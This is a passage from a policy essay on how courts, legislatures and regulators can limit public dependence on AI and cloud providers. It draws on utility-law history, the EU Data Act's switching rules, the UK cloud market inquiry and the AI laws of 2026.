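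These cases are not typical, and the slowest concerned access to information, not a payment, but even 12 months is too long for someone without food to wait. The time for BOSCO includes two appeals, while the South African case is not over. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the government's appeal had not yet been heard.

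The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* describes Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. An automated system ended her medical benefits after she missed an appointment while in hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

Judges can act faster by issuing a temporary order, as one did within 27 days of Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology. An American judge has to consider whether the user will probably win, whether the user would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair later, how an order would affect the other side and what the public interest requires. Someone who has lost dialysis can easily show such harm, but a shop that has lost its accounting software may not be able to. The public interest can weigh against users when the government says that national security depends on the provider. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to protect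 people who are not part of a lawsuit, so if a government cut off 100,000 people at once, their lawyers would probably need to bring a class action.

### Proof and the right to sue

Even a judge who acts quickly needs evidence. American disability examiners must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through a fixed series of screens and produces the official explanation of each decision. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) points out that when the program blocks a line of reasoning, the record that a court later reviews doesn't show it. In one update, the Social Security Administration stopped examiners from using a particular rule to decide claims, without changing the regulation. This may have prevented mistakes, but a similar change could hide an unlawful policy.

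Statistics can reveal that a service is cutting people off for their politics without proving that this happened to any particular person. Suppose a service cuts off 80 of 1,000 people who signed a petition, but only 20 of 1,000 similar people who did not. About 60 of the signers probably lost the service because they signed, but no one can tell which 60. American law helps a little. If a person proves that politics was a substantial reason for a government's decision, the government has to show that it would have made the same decision anyway.

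People also need standing, the right to bring a case. In federal court they have to show a real injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered a case against a credit agency that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list that included terrorists. Only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the error. By the same reasoning, a person an AI provider had secretly labelled disloyal might be unable to sue until somebody used the label against her.

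In 2024 the US Supreme Court dismissed a claim that federal officials had pressured social media companies to remove posts, because the users could not trace the removals to that pressure. A government that controls a provider through private phone calls would be very hard to sue for the same reason. Dutch law let organisations challenge SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, on behalf of the public without finding a person it had harmed.

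### When the government needs the defendant

A court that rules against a provider may still have trouble enforcing its order. It can fine the company and take its assets, as Brazil's Supreme Court did to X and Starlink. Brazil could manage without X, but if the ministries, the police and the court itself ran on the defendant's systems, a penalty that stopped those systems would harm the public more than the company.

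A dispute over the BlackBerry, a phone that many American officials used for email, shows how a government's reliance on a service might give a court reason for caution. A jury found in 2002 that the phone's Canadian maker, Research in Motion, had infringed another company's patents, and a judge later considered shutting down the service in the United States. The Justice Department asked him to make sure that government users would not lose their email. Research in Motion still paid $612.5 million to settle the case in 2006.

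Courts are therefore more likely to succeed with penalties that leave the service running. An order to restore one critic's account interrupts nobody else's service, and a fine that rises each day puts pressure on the company without shutting anything down. The company could threaten to leave, and the government might then prefer to let it defy the court. In the United States, the marshals who help enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department. A president can also pardon someone convicted of criminal contempt, although most lawyers think the pardon power does not cover the civil fines judges use to make people obey.

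A judge can also transfer control of a service to an official called a receiver. In 2006 a federal judge in California did this with medical care in the state's prisons, after finding that prisoners were dying needlessly. The transfer kept the service going and took control from the people who had run it badly, but the receiver still ran much of it nearly twenty years later. A receiver for an AI provider would need its models, its computers and engineers willing to stay. The judge might have no power over any of these that were in another country.

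Governments can ignore rulings too. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that after the BOSCO judgment, Civio was preparing new requests to challenge public bodies that refused to comply with the principles it had won. It had to start again with a separate request for each program.

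## What legislatures and regulators can do

Courts usually deal with one program or one customer at a time, so Civio had to start again with each Spanish agency. A legislature can set a rule for every agency and provider at once, before anyone loses a service. But most measures it can take affect only one or two of the four tests of dependence.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
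| Duty to serve everyone on equal terms | Makes selective withdrawal illegal | Someone has to decide which refusals are fair |
| Price control | Stops a provider using its price to exploit or punish customers | It can reward waste |
| Switching rules | Shorten the time it takes to leave | Providers have to redesign their systems |
| Separate ownership | Stops one firm using one service to control another | The firm loses any savings from running both |
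| Public provision | Adds a substitute | Taxpayers pay, and officials become controllers |
| Second supplier | Keeps a substitute ready | The customer pays twice for some of the work |
| Trained staff | Reduce the harm from a stoppage | Wages |

### Grain elevators and the duty to serve

In the early 1870s the grain of a vast farming region passed through warehouses in Chicago called elevators, and nine firms set the price of using them. Illinois imposed a maximum price in 1871. Ira Munn, who owned an elevator, argued that this took his property without due process, but in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. University of Groningen's *Supreme Court Case* gives Chief Justice Morrison Waite's reasoning, which ran roughly as follows:

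1. A government may regulate how people use their property when the public good requires it.
2. English law had long let legislatures cap the charges of businesses such as carriers, which served the public.
3. An owner who puts property to a use that matters to the whole community gives the public some control over that use.
4. Chicago's elevators mattered to the whole community in this way.
5. The legislature could therefore cap their prices.

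Justice Stephen Field objected in his dissent that the same reasoning would let a legislature fix the rent of every house, since people need homes more than grain stores. Waite accepted that legislatures might abuse the power, but thought that "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts." Later judges disagreed, and by 1898 they were checking whether regulated prices gave a company a fair return on its investment. In 1934, however, the Court let New York set the price of milk, even though the milk industry was not a monopoly. American legislatures can now regulate most prices as long as the company can earn a reasonable return.

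Waite also wrote that an owner could escape control by closing the business, which would have let a provider threaten to leave. Later utility laws generally required companies to get a regulator's permission before abandoning customers. Other laws protect individual households. Catherine Jackson had no constitutional case against her electricity company, but Pennsylvania now requires such companies to give written notice before a cutoff and restricts cutoffs in winter.

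Regulators often set a utility's prices with a simple formula:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × value of the company's assets)

Suppose an electricity company spends $60 million a year on fuel and wages, and its regulator lets it earn 8% a year on assets worth $500 million, which is $40 million. It can then collect $100 million a year, or 10 cents a unit if it sells a billion units. But if investors would have accepted 7%, every $100 million of needless equipment earns them $1 million a year more than they required, so the company has a reason to overbuild. This would be a serious problem in AI, where companies already spend enormous sums on chips that age within a few years. Prices for a given level of AI performance have also fallen so steeply that a price cap might be above the market price by the time it took effect.

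A duty to serve without discrimination has a better record. Before regulation, American railways secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50% while farmers paid full price (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, 2025). Congress banned such favours in 1887, but needed several more laws over the next two decades to make the ban effective. Khomyanin and Prüfer found almost no case of a traditional utility threatening to withhold service for an unrelated political purpose. Regulation may be part of the reason, but these companies also could not move their pipes and wires elsewhere.

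### Rules that make it easier to leave

The European Union's Data Act tries to shorten the time it takes to change cloud hosts. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025, as European Commission's *Data Act explained* sets out. They cover rented machines, platforms for building software and finished software that runs online. A customer who wants to move goes through these steps:

1. The customer gives notice, which the contract can't set at more than two months.
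2. The provider normally has 30 days to help with the move and has to keep the service running. If it can show that 30 days is technically impossible, it can take up to seven months.
3. The customer takes its data away. Software providers have to supply the data in a common format that machines can read. Companies that rent out machines have to help the customer get comparable results from the new host.
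4. The provider may charge only what the move costs it, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the move at all.

*The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Act still lets a provider impose a proportionate penalty on a customer who leaves a fixed-term contract early. A provider can also charge for moving data between hosts when a customer uses two at once, so the Act helps customers who want to leave more than those who want a permanent second supplier.

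The Act also does little to protect customers whose provider decides to stop serving them. Three months is fast for a large organisation to switch providers, but a hospital that has just lost its systems cannot wait that long. Customers cannot take everything with them either, because the Act exempts the provider's trade secrets. A benefits agency could recover its claimants' records and still have no system to decide their claims.

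The EU is considering changes to the Act, but they are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position. In November, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reports that the Council's text would exempt providers from most of the switching rules for contracts signed by 12 September 2025 if they had adapted most of a service's features to one customer. The original Act already exempts fully custom-built services. These exemptions save providers a lot of work, but specialised systems are the AI services most likely to create dependence, and a benefits agency that relies on one might find that the rules do not cover it.

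The Data Act is too recent for good evidence on whether it leads more customers to switch providers. A two-year inquiry by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British cloud market and that switching was "extremely rare" (Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026)). In July 2025 the inquiry recommended that the CMA consider a legal designation that would let it impose binding rules on both companies. In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary commitments instead.

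Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that by October both companies had stopped charging customers to move their data and had begun connecting their data centres to those of rivals. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across different clouds. Fees were probably not the biggest obstacle to switching. A rival host told the inquiry that technical differences between clouds mattered most, and Kirkwood (2026) adds in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* that retraining staff who know only one system is expensive. Regulators can ban fees quickly, but a ban doesn't remove the need for retraining.

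The Competition and Markets Authority has proposed binding powers over Microsoft's business software and must decide whether to adopt them by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). It wants to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft replies that its products, including Copilot, already work with other companies' products.

### Separate owners, public services and spare capacity

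Separating ownership stops a firm from using one service to win control of another. Until 1984 AT&T owned most of America's local telephone networks as well as the largest long-distance service, and its long-distance rivals needed its local lines to reach customers. An antitrust settlement split off the local networks. Long-distance competition grew and prices fell, but a typical household still had only one local telephone company.

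Similarly, separating cloud computing from AI models would stop a host from favouring its own model. It would not give a customer another host.

Governments can give customers a real alternative by providing a service themselves. But public ownership does not guarantee that customers keep a choice. In Lubbock, Texas, a city-owned electric utility competed with another utility until 2010, when it bought its rival's local network.

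A government may also own only part of what it needs. British officials built a tool called Consult to sort the public's responses to government proposals, but the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. The government could probably replace the model fairly easily because it owns the rest of the tool. To end the dependence completely, it would need a model it could run on its own machines.

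A law can require agencies to keep a second supplier, though officials find the extra cost hard to defend while nothing is going wrong. For years Congress paid for a second engine for the F-35 fighter, over the Pentagon's objections, so that the military would not depend on one manufacturer. Supporters expected the second engine to save money in the long run through competition and to protect the air force if one engine developed a fault. The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2011, after it had cost about $3 billion.

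An exit plan costs less than keeping a second supplier under contract. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to plan how they would replace the technology companies that support their most important work, and to test those plans where appropriate. A tested plan makes switching faster, although a bank with no second supplier under contract might still have to wait for one.

Keeping trained staff is often the most direct protection. In the earlier example of a benefits agency that handles 10,000 claims a week, keeping 250 caseworkers instead of 50 would let the agency decide half of its claims by hand. If each of the extra 200 costs $60,000 a year, the agency pays $12 million, or about $23 per claim. These figures are invented, but a legislature would have to weigh this kind of cost against the risk of a stoppage. The caseworkers would also need to decide some real claims every week,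 because people who only watch a machine may lose their skill.

### Cloud computing and AI as utilities

Some American campaigners want to apply utility law to cloud computing. Nie and colleagues propose that state utility commissions require cloud providers to publish their prices, treat customers equally and make their systems work together. Teachout (2025), in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, supports a stronger Open Markets Institute plan that would also make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses.

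Nie and colleagues argue that computing power suits this treatment because a host can measure it, sell it in standard units and offer the same service to everyone. Building data centres is also so expensive that few firms can compete. Search engines and social networks fit less well because they tailor what each person sees.

They add that cloud companies have already cut off customers for political reasons. In January 2021, after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, saying that Parler could not reliably remove posts encouraging violence. Parler found another host, but took about five weeks to get back online.

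The Parler case also shows that a duty to serve would be hard to write. Amazon could have used an exception for customers that endanger the public, but a law with no exceptions would require hosts to serve criminals. A workable rule might require hosts to give a written reason and a fast appeal, and to continue service in the meantime unless the danger was immediate.

AI models fit utility law less well than computing power does. A company may have good reasons to refuse a customer who seems to be designing a weapon, and it can make a model less helpful to one person without closing that person's account. There are also more models for customers to choose from than there are large cloud hosts. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) rejects such comparisons more generally, arguing that laws treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure end up contradicting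 one another. But a legislature could require equal access to a service without deciding which of these categories AI belongs in.

History supports several objections to utility regulation, including that regulators can come to serve the companies they regulate. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because he expected it to satisfy the public's wish for supervision and become friendlier to the railways over time. An AI regulator would face an extra temptation to favour the industry, because its own government buys AI. Privacy International argues that the United States, and increasingly Britain, act as customers and business partners of AI companies.

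Regulation can also protect established companies from competition. After 1935, new American trucking firms needed the same commission's permission to operate, and existing firms could object. When Congress relaxed the rules in 1980, thousands of firms entered the business and prices fell. AI companies are still competing hard, so a licence that only the largest could afford might create the monopoly it was supposed to control.

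The most serious objection is that a regulator with power over access could become another controller. If an executive could order a cloud company to drop a customer, it could silence a critic without a new law. Giving the power to an independent commission may not prevent this. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

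A legislature could reduce this danger by letting the regulator order a company to serve a customer, while allowing only courts to order a cutoff. This would deal directly with selective withdrawal of service. Price control is harder to justify, because there is little evidence that cloud hosts use prices to gain political power.

State commissions would have trouble regulating services that cross state lines. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that Illinois could not set rates for rail journeys into other states, and Congress created a federal railway commission the following year. A data centre in Virginia may serve customers in all fifty states, so Congress would probably have to act again.

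### Powers over the executive

These measures mostly restrain companies. When the executive controls the provider, a legislature has to restrain the executive instead.

**Budgets.** A legislature can forbid an agency to spend money on any AI contract that lacks an exit plan. This power works best before the agency signs. Once millions of people get their benefits through the system, cutting off its funding would hurt those people more than the agency's officials.

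Legislative committees can hold inquiries in which they demand contracts and question officials and company managers. They might uncover a private phone call that no court would hear about. But in the United States, if someone defies an order from Congress, the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute.

Congress could amend the procurement law that the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic to require a bad motive and a prior hearing, and to bar officials from treating the refusal of a contract term as a security risk.

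**Emergency powers.** An American president can declare a national emergency and use powers that Congress granted in advance. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto that vote, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him. Reformers in both parties have proposed that emergencies expire after 30 days unless Congress approves them. A president would then need a majority in both houses to continue an emergency, rather than just over a third of one house.

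A time limit would not have helped in every case. The export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models lasted 18 days. In that case, a duty to give a congressional committee detailed reasons within, say, three days would have been more useful.

Legislators also need to be able to evaluate what they are told. In Hadshar's scenario, the president could not check the economic forecast that stopped him from blocking a merger. A legislature with its own capable AI and staff who knew how to use it could test such a forecast. Auditors could use AI to search millions of benefit decisions for signs that opposition supporters were being treated worse. Forethought's analysis of AI-enabled coups recommends sharing powerful AI capabilities among several independent groups so that no one has exclusive access.

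The legislature's AI system should come from a different company than the executive's, or be an open-weight model run on the legislature's own machines. Otherwise both branches might make the same mistake or lose access on the same day. The US Congress has not always kept up the money and staff for its own technical advice. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995, and has since relied on other advisers, including its auditors, the Government Accountability Office.

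### What the AI laws of 2026 cover

The main recent AI laws are about safety, with a few provisions that bear on dependence.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main requirements | What it does about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, with most rules for high-risk uses delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Makers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious dangers | Bans harmful "social scoring" |
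| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Sets up planning for a public computing cluster |
| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January | Bans certain harmful uses | Bans social scoring by government |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Nothing direct |
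| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing direct |

Bans on social scoring could limit patronage. The EU bans using AI to score people on their behaviour or character if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. A government that ranked citizens by loyalty and closed the lowest scorers' medical accounts would almost certainly break this law. But the ban doesn't help people whose provider fails or leaves.

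The EU's code of practice for the most capable models lists four dangers that companies should assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself. The list does not include dependence. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make the related criticism that sorting AI by the risk of each use leaves control of the underlying infrastructure comparatively unexamined. The delayed rules may help indirectly, because they require human overseers who can overrule AI that decides who gets essential public benefits. An agency that took this requirement seriously would have to keep some staff who understood the claims it handles.

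The White House accord is weaker because nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump would choose someone to oversee it. An outside auditor might find a secret list of blocked customers, but the accord does not require a company to serve anyone or to help customers leave. It could also give the president another informal channel to the companies.

These measures were not designed to prevent dependence, so this is more a gap in the law than a failure of the measures themselves. The Data Act, which is not an AI law, does more to address dependence than any of them.

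### Whether dependent voters would support such laws

Voters who depend on a provider can campaign for its regulation, though their dependence might also make legislators hesitate to act. The law that Munn challenged came from such a campaign. In the early 1870s, farmers in Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin had few ways to get their crops to market without railways and grain elevators, and they helped persuade their legislatures to control railway or elevator charges.

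Railways in Wisconsin resisted the state's 1874 rate law, and railway building there almost stopped. Towns that wanted new lines blamed the law, and the legislature repealed its main provisions in 1876. Minnesota had already given up its strict rate law, and Iowa followed in 1878. Railway building had collapsed across the country after a financial panic in 1873, so people may have blamed the laws for the effects of a depression. Illinois kept its law, and Chicago's elevators could not move to another state.

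Dependence can create demand for a law and later make that law harder to keep. Voters are likely to support a rule that makes a provider treat them fairly while the service continues. Polls show that frequent users of AI want more regulation almost as much as other people do. A law is much harder to pass or keep when the provider can plausibly threaten to interrupt the service or stop new investment. In Khomyanin and Prüfer's model, a government that tolerates a provider's harmful politics for long enough may also no longer want to stop it.

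An agency can also replace its caseworkers with software much faster than new laws can take effect. The European Commission proposed the Data Act in February 2022, and the last switching charges end almost five years later. Britain began studying its cloud market in 2022 and still has no binding rules for it.

Acting early is also risky, because nobody knows which AI services will become essential. If the Illinois legislature of 1871 had capped the prices of every growing business, most of the caps would have been pointless and some harmful. This risk is a stronger argument against price controls and licences than against exit plans and trained staff, which cost relatively little and are easy to drop if they prove unnecessary.

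A benefits agency has the most bargaining power just before it signs its first contract. It can then insist on a copy of the system that it can run on its own machines, and on a year of help with the transition if it decides to leave. If it waits until renewal, after the caseworkers have gone, the supplier can refuse these terms.
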